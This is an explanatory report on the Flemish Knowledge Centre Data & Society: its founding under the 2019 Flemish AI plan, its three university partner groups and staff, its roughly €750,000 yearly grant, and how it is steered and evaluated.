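# Knowledge Centre Data &amp; Society: partners, funding and governance

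## Why Flanders set up the centre

The Knowledge Centre Data & Society (Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij) is a publicly funded centre in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium. It gives guidance on the legal, ethical and social aspects of artificial intelligence (AI) and data, mainly to companies and policymakers but also to civil society organisations and citizens. Three university research groups run it: imec-SMIT at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) and imec-MICT at Ghent University, which both study media and digital technology, and CiTiP, the centre for IT and intellectual property law at KU Leuven.

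The Flemish government planned the centre in March 2019 as a small part of the much larger Flemish AI plan. Technopolis (2024), the consultancy that later evaluated the plan, describes the plan's overall aim as promoting the digitalisation of business, particularly the adoption of AI. The centre's origin in a policy for promoting companies' use of AI, rather than for regulating AI, shaped its task and the arguments ministers made for it.

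### A region with its own innovation budget

Belgium is a federal state whose regions and language communities control much of the policy on economic development, research and innovation. Flanders, which has its own parliament and government, could therefore write and fund an AI strategy without the federal government. It also had new money to spend. According to the Vlaamse overheid, the Flemish administration, the 2019 budget added €280 million a year for economy, science and innovation, plus €120 million in one-off investment. Together with smaller increases in earlier years, that made €500 million a year in extra funding over the 2014–2019 term.

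The Department of Economy, Science and Innovation (EWI) was in charge. It prepared policy for the minister and coordinated it across the administration. Its overview of core tasks for 2020 also lists drafting policy notes, handling parliamentary questions and reporting to the European Commission and the OECD. *Budgetten voor het Vlaams wetenschaps- en innovatiebeleid* (2019), EWI's guide to the science and innovation budget, includes the four Flemish strategic research centres among the bodies the department finances. One of these is imec, which works on nanoelectronics and digital technology and has ties to the VUB and Ghent groups in the Knowledge Centre. In 2025 the government merged EWI with the Department of Work and Social Economy to form WEWIS.

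VLAIO, the Flemish agency for innovation and entrepreneurship, handled most of the government's direct dealings with companies. It gives businesses subsidies and funds advice to them. EWI and VLAIO divided the AI plan roughly according to whether the work involved dealing directly with companies, and EWI was responsible for the centre.

### From a benchmark study to a plan

In spring 2018 EWI hired the consultancy PwC to map AI activity in Flanders, compare the region with others inside and outside Europe, and recommend what the government could do. EWI presented the results to stakeholders on 3 July at an event it organised with Agoria, the federation of technology companies. About 130 people from government, universities and business came. According to EWI's *Plan van aanpak voor de in 2023 geplande evaluaties* (2022), its preparatory document for evaluating the plan, the event led to a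 coordination group from the same three sectors, which drafted a strategy with the stakeholders.

On 21 September 2018, before the AI strategy was finished, the Flemish government announced that about €30 million of the coming year's increase in research funds would go to AI. Philippe Muyters, then the innovation minister, presented an action plan covering research, industrial applications and supporting measures. He told Computable, an IT trade publication, that Flanders could join the leading group more by serving as a "living lab" for applications from home and abroad than by inventing everything itself.

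VARIO, the council that advises the Flemish government on innovation and enterprise, published its opinion in December 2018. It welcomed a recurring €30 million but said the programme should focus mainly, in both content and budget, on the needs of the companies, public bodies and non-profit organisations that would use AI. VARIO accepted that Flemish research expertise was an important lever, but did not want the strengths and ambitions of AI knowledge suppliers to limit the programme. BNVKI, the Benelux association for AI researchers, described the €30 million plan as based on VARIO's advice. The government had already named the amount in September, so the advice could have influenced how the money was divided more than the total.

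The government approved the plan on 22 March 2019, along with a parallel plan for cybersecurity. Its reasons, set out in the Vlaamse Regering's *Vlaams Beleidsplan Artificiële Intelligentie* (2019), were mostly economic. The consultancy McKinsey had sorted 41 countries into four groups by their readiness for AI and placed Belgium in the second, behind the United States and China. But Belgium ranked in the middle on many indicators, and the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and Finland did better. Several neighbours had already adopted AI strategies, and the government concluded that Flanders would have to invest to stay competitive.

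In the plan's short passage on ethics, the Flemish government accepted that concerns about AI were often justified, citing Amazon's recruitment tool, which had produced discriminatory results. But it also complained that debates about new technology tended to get stuck on unwanted effects and miss the opportunities, for example in health care. It proposed "ethics by design", meaning that developers should deal with ethical questions while they are still designing a system and can change it. The European Commission had by then made "human-centric AI" its starting point, and the European coordinated plan of December 2018 presented ethical AI as a way for Europe to distinguish itself globally. A centre for ethics was therefore compatible with the Flemish plan's focus on competitiveness.

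### Three strands and their budgets

The Flemish AI plan has three strands:

| Strand | Yearly budget | Main use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Research | about €12 million | strategic basic research at universities and research centres |
| Use by companies | €15 million | advice, shared projects and subsidies through VLAIO |
| Supporting measures | about €5 million | training, public awareness, and ethical and legal guidance |

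The research strand funds work on four problems: making complex decisions from data and knowledge, running AI on small devices with little energy, getting several AI systems to cooperate, and getting AI to work smoothly with people. imec coordinates the strand, and all five Flemish universities and four strategic research centres take part. According to Departement EWI's *The three parts more in detail*, an English account of the plan, the programme includes about 150 doctoral students, 100 researchers and 90 professors.

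VLAIO runs the strand for companies. It tries to reach a very wide group of firms with information and events, gives several thousand of them coaching or advice each year, and then supports hundreds in using AI and dozens in doing their own research. At €15 million, this is the largest strand, which fits VARIO's wish to put users first, although research still receives more than a third of the total.

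Some accounts of the plan, such as imec's *Flanders invests 30 million in artificial intelligence* (2019), give €30 million a year. Others, such as *Flemish Policy Plan AI* (2025) in the OECD's policy database, give €32 million. Both figures come from the plan itself. Its three strands add up to €32 million, but the government moved only €30 million out of its budget reserve to pay for them. The €2 million difference equals the budget for the planned call for projects at university colleges, which appears in the breakdown but seems to have no line of its own in the transfer.

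### The centre beside VAIA and amai!

The centre is part of the plan's supporting measures, where most of the money goes to education. According to EWI, training receives €3 million a year, split equally among highly educated people, secondary schools and the workplace. Public awareness receives about €1.1 million. The €750,000 for ethical, legal and social aspects is the centre's subsidy and makes up a little over 2 per cent of the whole plan's budget.

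The Flemish AI Academy, VAIA, handles the training for highly educated people. All Flemish universities and university colleges work together in it. One branch teaches doctoral students who have no background in computer science but want to apply AI in their own field. The other offers courses to professionals, such as one on AI for general practitioners. EWI expected this second branch to support itself after three years. VAIA was not meant to replace the institutions' regular degree programmes or the courses that industry federations already offered.

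The centre's public awareness work ranges from short television broadcasts to citizen science. The best-known project is amai!, which the centre began in 2020 with Scivil, the Flemish centre for citizen science. It brings citizens and AI experts together to develop AI projects on subjects such as health, mobility and climate. To reach the general public, the government's original plan relied instead on a free online course, modelled on a successful Finnish one and meant to give 100,000 Flemings a basic knowledge of AI within three years.

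VAIA teaches people to work with AI, amai! involves the public, and the centre deals with what organisations may and should do with the technology. In practice these roles overlap, because the centre also contributes to amai! and runs its own training. The centre's recent notice for a student job, Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij's *Vacature jobstudent*, describes one position working for both the centre and amai! at public events in the autumn of 2026.

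### What the government asked the centre to do

The March 2019 plan provided for a "Kenniscentrum Ethiek" (knowledge centre for ethics), not a Knowledge Centre Data & Society. It was to serve government, business, social organisations, education and research, and citizens. The centre would follow international developments in the ethical handling of AI on its own initiative, in sectors from biotechnology to mechanical engineering and food, and give expert advice when Flemish policymakers had a question or a problem arose. Two months later, imec was still describing a "think tank for AI and ethics" made up of specialists from universities and industry.

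The centre that opened differed somewhat from the original plan. Its field had widened from ethics to include law and social effects, and from AI to data in general. Three university groups ran it, whereas imec had spoken of a mix of academics and people from industry. Its main product was also no longer to be just advice. Computable reported at the opening that the centre would turn the three groups' research into accessible and practical reports, guidelines and toolkits for companies, policymakers, civil society and the general public. Apparently the groups already had much of the knowledge, but in a form that few people outside universities would use.

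The AI barometer, a 2021 survey of Flemish companies carried out after the centre was set up, gives some support to the government's view that legal and ethical guidance could help adoption. It found that a quarter of the companies used AI and that the main obstacle for the rest was a lack of knowledge, of law and ethics as well as of the technology. The survey does not show whether firms that receive such guidance go on to use AI, or to use it better.

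Departement EWI later described the centre's task in more detail. The centre writes policy advice for the government and develops guidelines with companies to help them avoid unwanted effects when they build or introduce AI, such as systematically disadvantaging a particular group of people. Its work also covers privacy and data protection. Each year, it surveys how far citizens accept and trust AI to give policymakers information about the public.

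The centre's budget is small, so it could hardly advise every Flemish company individually. According to VUB TechTransfer, the university's technology transfer office, the centre instead gives umbrella organisations, such as those that represent businesses, up-to-date knowledge, guidelines and programmes for training trainers. These organisations pass the knowledge on through their own channels, so how much reaches an individual firm depends a good deal on them.

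Two examples illustrate how the centre has carried out its mandate. After the European Union changed several deadlines in the AI Act, its law on artificial intelligence, the centre published a timeline in August 2026 to show organisations when each obligation applies to them. The timeline appeared in *brAInfood*, the centre's series of short explanatory publications. For policymakers, the centre worked with UNESCO's team for the ethics of AI and with Digitaal Vlaanderen, the Flemish government's digital agency, on a shared vision of how the Flemish administration should govern its use of AI. It summarised the findings in *Geef je AI-principes een ruggengraat*.

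Citizens are less clearly a target group. The government named them as one in 2019, and Computable's report on the opening included the general public. The centre's 2026 job notice lists companies and policymakers as the target groups in one paragraph and adds civil society and citizens in another. Perhaps the centre writes mainly for organisations and relies largely on amai! to reach citizens.

### Approval, grant and opening

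On 22 March 2019, the Flemish government (Vlaamse Regering) approved a policy that reserved money for an ethics body, but it did not yet found the centre or choose who would run the body. It wrote that the details of the supporting measures would be worked out later and that the usual decision procedures would apply when the money was spent. The accompanying decree, Vlaamse Regering (2019), moved funds between lines of the 2019 budget, but awarding a grant to the universities took a separate decision.

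The government had also ruled out new legal structures for carrying out the plan. The programme was to run through existing organisations, with government, research institutions and companies working together. A partnership of three existing research groups fits that rule. It also explains why sources disagree about who established the centre. VUB TechTransfer writes that the Flemish government did, while Computable writes that the research groups did. The government conceived and paid for the centre, and the groups set it up.

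Muyters had left office before the public opening, so Hilde Crevits, the new innovation minister, opened the centre on the VUB campus in Brussels. She called science and technology the engine of social progress but said they also require deep ethical reflection and frameworks for testing new developments against ethical standards. She argued that such frameworks would widen public support for digitalisation and AI and could let Flanders, Belgium and Europe make a difference against the world's great powers. Both arguments were already in the plan. Neither is mainly about limiting what companies may do with AI, although a centre that examines AI honestly will sometimes have to advise against using it.

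The exact opening date is uncertain because Computable's article is undated. Crevits took over innovation when a new Flemish government entered office in October 2019, so the centre cannot have opened before then. That government's policy note for 2019–2024 already named the three universities as partners in a centre that was still being set up, and in 2020 the centre started amai! with Scivil. The centre most likely opened in late 2019 or in 2020, at least half a year after the government approved the plan.

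## The three research groups, their tasks and their staff

The staff of the Knowledge Centre Data & Society are researchers and project staff at its three partner universities. CiTiP supplies the legal guidance, while imec-SMIT coordinates the centre and does most of the centre's work on ethics and participation. The role of imec-MICT is much harder to establish.

### imec-SMIT at the VUB

SMIT (Studies in Media, Innovation & Technology) started at the VUB in 1990 and is also part of imec. It had around 160 people in 2025, far more than the centre could support on its small subsidy. Its researchers use social science methods to study users, businesses and policy together. Its six research units cover subjects ranging from news and media economics to digital health, data governance and digital inclusion.

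SMIT classes the centre as an outreach programme, alongside Mediawijs and Mediapunt, rather than as one of these units. Mediawijs, a programme of the Flemish government and imec, helps people in Flanders and Brussels to use digital media critically. Mediapunt does research on media use and shares Flemish media research through reports and workshops. The label fits the groups' promise at the opening to make their research usable outside universities. Because of the other two programmes, running a public knowledge centre is also familiar work for SMIT.

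Most of the centre's known staff work at SMIT, and several specialise in "ethics in practice". In SMIT's profile of Willemien Laenens, a project and communication assistant at the centre, the term covers ethical reflection at every stage of an AI system's life, from design to use and evaluation. Laenens also looks at how employees can have a say when their employer introduces AI. Jonne van Belle, an industrial design engineer, works on tools that help organisations with the same questions. Nathan Pelgrims, a research and projects assistant, studied philosophy and communication. According to his SMIT profile, he helps organisations make ethical, social and legal decisions about AI, especially at work, and also contributes to amai!. In December 2025 SMIT also listed Michiel Vaes, a sociologist who works on smart cities, data privacy and public outreach, as a member of the centre.

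Dennis Vanden Auweele, an ethicist, joined the centre in April 2026 after working on policy at the Flemish Peace Institute, Hasselt University and the Flanders Human Rights Institute. According to his SMIT profile, he works on ethical and legal issues, including automated decision-making, so the VUB covers some legal questions as well as Leuven.

Some SMIT staff work for the centre only part-time. According to SMIT, Van Belle, for example, also works on PEER, an EU-funded project on how people and AI systems interact and how multidisciplinary teams can develop human-centred AI. This is close to what she does for the centre, so each job presumably helps with the other. A list of the centre's staff is therefore a poor guide to how many hours of work the centre gets.

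### CiTiP at KU Leuven

CiTiP is part of KU Leuven's Faculty of Law and Criminology. Its fields include data protection, AI and robotics, intellectual property and cybersecurity. CiTiP calls itself a "partner" of imec, which sounds like a looser tie than SMIT's, and its name does not include "imec".

CiTiP follows new legislation for the centre and explains to organisations what the legislation requires of them. Thomas Gils, a research associate, is responsible for the policy monitor and policy prototyping, according to his profile at the International Institute of Communications, a forum for communications policy. The centre uses the policy monitor to track policy and legislation. Policy prototyping tests a rule or guideline with the people who would have to apply it, to find out where it is unclear or unworkable. Gils also informs policymakers, companies, public institutions and civil society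 about the law on AI, and his recent research is on the transparency requirements in the AI Act.

His colleague Wannes Ooms specialises in AI and data regulation and in liability, meaning who has to pay when something goes wrong. He shares knowledge about regulation and helps write legal guidelines. Another colleague, Lotte Cools, works on data governance and data protection, and has also been involved in a feasibility study for a Flemish health data space. She previously worked at the European Parliament and in the litigation chamber of the Belgian data protection authority, which handles complaints about personal data.

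The legal staff also publish academic work. In 2022, Gils wrote about tort law and damage caused by AI systems with Elias Van Gool and Jan De Bruyne. De Bruyne, a Leuven researcher, has been responsible for CiTiP as a whole since January 2024, according to researchportal.be's *Jan De Bruyne*. His main subject is liability for AI, which Ooms covers for the centre, so at least on this subject the centre can draw on research that CiTiP does independently of it.

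### imec-MICT at Ghent University

imec-MICT is Ghent University's research group for media, innovation and technology. Computable describes it as an imec research group at the university, and researchportal.be's *Lieven De Marez* lists one of its professors under both institutions. De Marez studies users and digital innovation and comments publicly on the results of the imec.digimeter, a recurring survey of how Flemings use digital technology. His colleague Ralf De Wolf works on privacy, data-driven technologies and media literacy. De Wolf was a junior researcher at SMIT from 2011 to 2015 and joined the Ghent group in 2016, according to i4s, a network of which he is a member. The two groups therefore have people in common as well as subjects.

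All this describes the group's expertise but does not show what the group does for the centre. The centre's job notice names imec-MICT as one of the three partners but gives it no particular task. The same is true of the centre's entry in the OECD's policy database, *Knowledge Centre for Data and Society* (2025), and the VUB technology transfer office's page on the centre, *Knowledge Center Data & Society*.

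The yearly survey of citizens that Departement EWI lists among the centre's tasks may fall to the Ghent group, which carries out surveys of this kind. In June 2020 Martens, De Wolf and Evens questioned 1,082 Flemings, a sample representative by gender, age and education, for *Algoritmes en Artificiële Intelligentie in een medische context*. About 67 per cent considered AI useful and 64 per cent expected it to bring risks. More than four in five thought government had an important task, such as making sure that algorithms are fair and transparent. Seventy-two per cent trusted medical organisations with their data, while under 3 per cent trusted social media or technology companies with it.

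The 2020 survey could have been the centre's work or a separate project of the Ghent group. Its subject fits the centre's task, and so does its date, soon after the centre's start. But the publication carries only the Ghent group's name and does not mention the centre, and Ghent researchers also do survey work on AI for the Flemish government directly. Tom Evens, one of the survey's three authors, later worked with Standaert, Lecocq and colleagues on *AI-Barometer* (2026), a survey of companies' use of AI that the department WEWIS published under its own name.

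### Who leads the centre

Both of the centre's known coordinators work at SMIT. Rob Heyman, a senior researcher there, studies participatory methods, which bring lawyers, civil society and future users into an innovation project while it is under way so that their values can influence the result. The approach is close to the "ethics by design" that the government asked for in 2019. In March 2026, his profile on the website of FARI, a Brussels AI institute, still listed him as "a coordinator" of the centre.

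The indefinite article is probably deliberate, because Pieter Duysburgh shares the job. The VUB has described him as co-coordinator, and his SMIT profile listed him as operational lead in May 2026. He studied sociology and journalism and managed projects on digital inclusion before this role. Besides managing the centre, he works on its projects about ethics in practice and employee participation, helps with amai! and belongs to SMIT's communication team. The titles suggest that Duysburgh runs the centre day to day while Heyman focuses more on its general direction, but neither man's profile specifies how they divide the work. Both were in post in spring 2026 and probably still are in December.

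Heyman also has contacts in the rest of the Flemish AI plan. With De Moor, De Vos and colleagues, he wrote a paper in *AI in Vlaanderen* on the development of AI, with advice for policymakers. He and his four co-authors work across the plan's research programme, VAIA and the centre. These contacts give the centre an informal link with the technical researchers, whose strand of the plan has a budget sixteen times the centre's subsidy.

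It is less clear which professor is responsible for the centre at each university. De Bruyne is responsible for CiTiP and De Marez is a professor in the Ghent group, but neither's research profile links them to the centre. A professor can head a research group while someone else manages its share of a joint project, so neither position is good evidence of a role in the centre.

There is no reliable headcount either. Public profiles connect eleven people with the centre in recent years. Seven are at SMIT and three at CiTiP. CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection, listed the eleventh, Sultan Erdogan, under the centre's name in July 2026 without mentioning a university. The total is only a rough indication of size because the CiTiP lawyers' profiles are undated, some of the people may have left, other staff may have no public profile, and several people also work outside the centre.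 The split between the groups is also uncertain, since the lack of named staff at Ghent could simply mean that the group does not advertise who works on the centre.

### Legal form and employment

The centre almost certainly has no legal personality, which it would need to sign contracts, own property or employ people in its own name. The government had ruled out new legal structures for the AI plan, and Departement EWI (2023) later confirmed that none had been created. The OECD entry lists the Flemish department, not the centre, as the responsible organisation. ECOOM's *General data about Kenniscentrum Data en Maatschappij*, an entry in a registry of Flemish organisations, puts the centre in the category "Facility", which fits a shared service better than an independent association. These two entries are weak evidence on their own, since database compilers may name a funder or choose a category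 for convenience, but they agree with the department's account.

In the summer of 2026 the Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij advertised for a student to work at least two days a week on average, from 15 September 2026 to 31 January 2027. Candidates had until 31 August to apply through the VUB's website for student jobs. The centre chooses the work, but the VUB employs the student under its usual rules on pay and contracts. The student joins an interdisciplinary team "within the VUB" that works with partners from Ghent and Leuven.

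The student represents both the centre and amai! at events such as a technology festival in October and the Flemish science day in November. The student also prepares workshops and citizen panels, takes notes, writes up participants' contributions, and helps with news items and social media. Duysburgh and Pelgrims divide their time between the centre and amai! too.

The lawyers in Leuven hold their posts at KU Leuven but work on a programme with coordinators in Brussels. Unlike the director of an independent institute, the coordinators cannot hire or dismiss them, and presumably have to agree with CiTiP on who is available and for what. The arrangement lets the centre use established research groups without building its own legal and social science departments.

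### The training days as joint work

VUB lists fourteen speakers for the centre's training days for professionals: four from CiTiP, five from SMIT and five from outside the universities. The list probably dates from 2024 or earlier, because one speaker's biography still describes the AI Act as "upcoming".

CiTiP provided the four academic lawyers. Ooms, Cools and Gils work for the centre. The fourth, Pierre Dewitte, is a CiTiP researcher whose biography does not mention the centre. He studies how software developers can build data protection rules into their systems, and he has taken part in legal actions over the use of personal data in online advertising and AI. SMIT supplied Heyman, Duysburgh, Van Belle and Laenens, who work on ethics in practice and on involving employees and other users. It also supplied Kristýna Sirka Kacarfírkovà, a doctoral researcher who works on explainable AI and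 on how people interact with robots. Her biography does not mention the centre either. As she and Dewitte illustrate, the partnership lets the centre borrow specialists from its parent groups for a particular occasion.

The outside speakers came from organisations that use AI or have to deal with its consequences. Jelle Hoedemaekers represented the technology federation Agoria, and Gert-Jan Fraeyman of the law firm Van Bael & Bellis advises clients on IT contracts and data protection. Bart Magnus and Matthias Priem work at meemoo, the Flemish institute for archives, which has more than eight million digital items and uses AI to describe archive material so that people can search it. Lieven Bossuyt runs Lichtwerk, a social enterprise that works with assistive technology. Such speakers can describe problems that the university researchers know mainly from their studies.

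None of the fourteen belonged to imec-MICT at the time, although Priem had worked at Ghent University earlier in his career. The traceable contributions to this joint training programme came from Leuven and Brussels. One programme is too little evidence to conclude that the Ghent group takes no part in the centre's teaching, and a group that concentrated on surveys would have less reason to send speakers to a course on law and ethics.

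## Who pays for the centre and how the funding was renewed

The Flemish government pays for the Knowledge Centre Data & Society with a grant of about €750,000 a year. The money comes from the science and innovation budget, which EWI managed until the end of 2024 and WEWIS has managed since. The OECD's entry on the centre, *Knowledge Centre for Data and Society*, and VUB's *knowledge center data society* both list only EWI as the funder. After the first period of the Flemish AI plan ended in 2023, the grant continued at almost the same amount, but it is unclear which decision or agreement the later funding is based on.

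### The amounts from 2019 to 2026

Departement EWI's overview of its core tasks and budgets lists €750,000 for the centre in 2023, the same yearly amount as in the original plan. The overview gives this as 0.750, in millions of euros. The next year's figures confirm the unit, because the amounts for the thirteen institutions in the centre's category add up to EWI's total of €49.3 million only if 0.750 means €750,000.

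Departement EWI's annual plan for 2023, *Jaarondernemingsplan 2023*, lists the same amount and specifies that the figures are commitment credits. *Jaarondernemingsplan 2024* keeps the centre's funding at €750,000. For 2025, Departement WEWIS budgeted €756,000.

| Year | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2021 | €0.75 million a year | original budget; amounts granted unknown |
| 2022 | €0.75 million | original budget; no separate line for the centre in EWI's overview |
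| 2023 | €0.750 million | commitment credit |
| 2024 | €0.750 million | commitment credit |
| 2025 | €0.756 million | commitment credit |
| 2026 | unknown | |

A commitment credit is the most that a department may promise to spend during the year, so it does not prove that the money was paid. In some parts of the Flemish budget the difference is large. Vlaamse Regering's *Beleids- en begrotingstoelichting naar aanleiding van de begrotingsuitvoering 2023* (2024), the government's account of how it carried out the 2023 budget, shows that it committed only €8.2 million of the €20.05 million available for business parks. Fixed subsidies to research institutions are more predictable. The Royal Flemish Academy (KVAB) and the Institute of Tropical Medicine, which are in the same category as the centre, received exactly what the 2023 budget set aside for them. The centre's grant is probably just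 as predictable, in which case the amounts in the table are close to what it received.

It is unclear how the centre was funded in 2022. Departement EWI's *Jaarondernemingsplan* for that year lists eleven institutions in the category, and the centre is not one of them. The centre must have had money, since it was already running amai! with Scivil. Departement EWI also writes that all parts of the AI plan were fully under way in 2021 and that the government meant to continue them in 2022. The centre joined the category in 2023, together with EnergyVille, which works on energy. EWI may therefore have moved existing spending to a different heading rather than started paying for something new.

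The change of heading may still matter a little. In its plans for 2023 and 2024, EWI calls the money in these overviews "structural", in contrast to the one-off funds that Flanders was spending on economic recovery. So by 2023 at the latest, the department was treating the centre as a recurring expense. The funding still isn't guaranteed, because the government has to include it in each new budget.

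The amount of funding for 2026 is unknown. The centre was still recruiting that year, including for a student job that runs into January 2027, so it evidently still had funding and expected that to continue into the new year.

### What the grant is worth

The centre receives €750,000 a year. Based on the original budgets, this is 15 per cent of the roughly €5 million a year for supporting measures and about 2.3 per cent of the AI plan's €32 million. EWI's funding for the research strand rose from €12 million in 2023 to €14.1 million in 2024, while the centre's did not change. If the rest of the plan stayed the same, the centre's share of the plan fell to 2.2 per cent.

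In 2023, 2024 and 2025, the centre had the second-smallest budget of the thirteen institutions in its category, after Antwerp Management School. Meise Botanic Garden, which had the largest, received €20.2 million in 2024, about 27 times as much as the centre.

Inflation has probably reduced what the grant can buy. Staff costs in Flemish research rise automatically with prices, and did so several times in 2021 and 2022. The government raised the research strand's funding to cover part of the extra cost, according to *De evaluatie van het Vlaams Beleidsplan Artificiële Intelligentie*, the Technopolis evaluation of the plan (Van der Graaf, Scholten and colleagues, 2023). The centre's 2024 budget, however, was the same as in the original plan. Unless the universities made up the difference, it could pay for fewer hours of work than five years earlier.

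The centre got no increase in 2024 and 0.8 per cent in 2025. In the same budget, Vlerick Business School and the Orpheus Institute, which does research on music, each received about 1.6 per cent more in 2024 and another 1 per cent in 2025. The KVAB's budget, like the centre's, did not rise in 2024.

The breakdown of the centre's spending is not public. In the research strand, 73 per cent of the subsidy for 2019–2023 went to staff, 22 per cent to overhead and 5 per cent to operating costs. If the centre divided its grant the same way, it would have around €550,000 a year for salaries. This estimate is rough, because the centre organises workshops and publishes guides and may well have higher operating costs than a research programme. That amount would pay for a small team, which fits what is known about the staff.

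### From the department to the universities

Since the centre almost certainly lacks legal personality, one or more of its partner institutions must receive the money and account for it. EWI's and WEWIS's overviews list only the centre's name and an amount, so they do not identify the formal recipient.

The VUB is the most obvious candidate to receive the grant, since SMIT coordinates the centre and the VUB employs its student workers. The department could equally well pay each of the three universities directly. Imec, which already coordinates the research strand, could also administer the grant on behalf of the partners, even though the centre's budget is separate from imec's larger regular subsidy (€157.4 million in 2025).

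How the money is divided among the three groups is just as uncertain. Most of the known staff work at SMIT, so there is no particular reason to assume equal shares, although staff numbers are a poor guide to how much money each group receives. Equal shares would have given each group €250,000 in 2024.

The two main possibilities for funding the centre are a new grant decision every year and an agreement for several years. Multi-year agreements, called covenants, are common among institutions in the centre's category. According to the Vlaamse Regering's account of the 2023 budget, the KVAB had one for 2018–2023 and the Institute of Tropical Medicine had one for 2020–2024. The Flanders Marine Institute (VLIZ) has one for 2022–2026 that includes objectives and performance indicators.

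A covenant usually ends with an evaluation, after which the government and the institution negotiate a new one. This often takes longer than planned. The KVAB was still negotiating when its covenant ran out, so the parties extended it by a year. The covenant with the Alamire Foundation, which studies early music from the Low Countries, was due to end in July 2023 but continued automatically for another year, even though the foundation had received a positive evaluation in 2022.

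The centre may also have a covenant, which would fit its place in this category and its steady budget. But the budget doesn't settle the question, because yearly decisions that repeated the previous year's amount would produce the same figures. The way the government pays for AI research is not evidence of how it pays for the centre, because van der Graaf and colleagues found that the strands of the AI plan were funded through different arrangements.

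### What happened after 2023

EWI describes the AI plan as a long-term programme with a yearly investment, so it is probably an exaggeration to say that the centre's funding ran out in 2023 and the government had to decide whether to save it.

The plan did not provide for an external evaluation. The EWI officials in charge of it requested one in 2021 so that outside experts could assess the plan's impact after five years. The evaluators therefore studied the years 2019–2023. The centre's first grant may have covered the same years, but the evaluation period does not establish that.

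The evaluators finished in September 2023 and advised EWI to continue the plan, with more specific and measurable goals for each strand. EWI then budgeted €750,000 for the centre in 2024, the same as the year before. It is unknown whether EWI renewed the funding by signing a new agreement, extending an old one or taking a separate decision for the year.

The research programme's plan for 2024–2028 covers only the research strand, so it is not the missing basis for the centre's funding. The plan adds a theme called "Responsible AI" in response to public concerns. This theme is close to the centre's own field, so a reader could easily mistake the plan for a five-year renewal of the whole AI plan, including the centre. The different budgets for 2024 also suggest that EWI set the two amounts separately.

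### The merger into WEWIS

The Flemish government reorganised the centre's funder in two steps. On 1 January 2024 it combined three policy areas: economy, science and innovation; work and social economy; and agriculture. A year later it merged the departments for the first two into WEWIS, while agriculture kept its own agency.

By then there was also a new government. Matthias Diependaele became minister-president on 30 September 2024, with responsibility for economy, science, innovation and industry. WEWIS also comes under Zuhal Demir for work and skills, and under Hilde Crevits, who had opened the centre as innovation minister, for the social economy. The department writes a separate yearly plan for each minister, and the centre is in Diependaele's. He took over responsibility for it from Jo Brouns, under whom it had received its 2023 grant.

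Neither change seems to have affected the grant much. WEWIS kept the centre in the same category, among thirteen specialised knowledge institutions, and budgeted €6,000 more for it than EWI had. Several other institutions received increases of around 1 per cent in the same year, so the extra money was probably an ordinary adjustment for rising costs. The OECD entry still listed EWI as the funder in July 2025, half a year after the merger, but it was most likely using the old name.

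Diependaele's wider portfolio might matter more in the long run, because it includes digitalisation. Departement WEWIS's *Speurgids 2025* (2026), the yearly guide to the science and innovation budget, lists AI among the Flemish priorities for the digital transition, alongside cybersecurity and chips. His foreword to the guide is mainly about industry. He wants to free companies from excessive rules and paperwork and to hear how the government can offer them legal certainty. The centre's explanations of the AI Act could help with legal certainty, although his foreword does not mention the centre. The centre's grant is a very small item for him, about one euro in 7,000 of the €5.3 billion the guide covers.

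### amai! and other possible income

There is no evidence that the centre earns money from any of its other activities. The best documented is amai!, whose organisers consulted citizens and civil society groups at length in 2021 to select four AI projects for 2022. Each project could receive up to €75,000, so the first round could cost at most €300,000, equal to 40 per cent of the centre's yearly grant. The money was for the selected projects, not the centre.

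EWI counts amai! under public awareness, which has its own budget of about €1.1 million a year. The four projects would have used a little over a quarter of that budget if all the money came from there. The two budgets are harder to separate for the staff time spent organising the programme, because some people work for both the centre and amai!. The centre's grant might pay for some of the work on amai!, or amai! might pay for part of their time.

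The training days for professionals could bring in fees, but it is not clear whether the centre or the university organising the course would keep them. EWI's description of the centre's task includes no self-financing target like the one for VAIA's professional courses.

EWI presents the guidelines that the centre develops with companies as part of the centre's public task and does not mention a charge, so the companies may well be getting for free the kind of tailored work that a consultancy would charge for.

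Funding for outside projects is the easiest to confuse with the centre's income, because the same people work on them. The EU money for PEER, for example, supports research at SMIT rather than the centre, although Van Belle works for both. Funding for Cools's work on health data at CiTiP could be confused with the centre's income in the same way.

Van der Graaf and colleagues found that partners in the research strand of the Flemish AI programme raised more in external funding than they received in subsidy, mostly from other public sources, and that the ratio of external funding to subsidy grew from 2.5 in 2020 to 3.4 in 2022. There is no comparable figure for the centre. Its partner groups can apply for research grants under their own names, and would have little reason to apply through the centre, which cannot sign contracts.

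## Who steers the centre and how it is evaluated

Two steering groups oversee the Knowledge Centre Data & Society. One deals only with the centre, and almost no information about this group is public. The other, the AI Steering Group, formally coordinates the whole Flemish AI plan. Technopolis examined the centre only briefly in its 2023 evaluation for EWI.

### The AI Steering Group

EWI and VLAIO led the creation of the AI Steering Group, and the Flemish government chose its members in June 2019. The group meets four times a year. According to Departement EWI, it assesses how the plan is working and its impact, makes changes where necessary, and reviews the performance indicators once a year.

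Departement EWI lists ten permanent members. The list dates from Hilde Crevits's time as innovation minister, so some may have left since. Filip Pintelon of the technology company Barco was chairman. Two other members came from the companies Siemens and DataStories, and three from the business organisations Agoria, Voka and Unizo. The other four represented Ghent University, KU Leuven, imec and Vlhora, the council of Flemish university colleges. The VUB and the universities of Hasselt and Antwerp apparently took turns in another seat, as did the research centres VITO, VIB and Flanders Make.

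Business therefore held six of the ten permanent seats, which fits a plan to get companies to use AI. No trade union or consumer organisation belonged to the group, although the centre works on employee participation and on citizens' trust in AI. Rob Heyman, one of the centre's coordinators, was not a member but usually attended as an expert, along with the coordinators of the research programme and VAIA. He could presumably raise ethical and social questions there.

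The institutions behind the centre also belonged to the group. Ghent University, KU Leuven and imec were permanent members, and the VUB was a member by rotation. They therefore helped oversee a plan that paid for their own researchers. This overlap results from how the government organised the plan, but it makes the group a poor substitute for an outside evaluator of the centre.

VUB's page about the centre mentions a steering committee that includes Professor Hugo Thienpont. This is almost certainly the AI Steering Group, where Thienpont represented the VUB, and not the centre's own committee.

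Van der Graaf and colleagues, who carried out the Technopolis evaluation, found that in practice the AI Steering Group worked more as a sounding board than as a steering body. The people involved liked this arrangement, but several members were often absent and did not always send a replacement.

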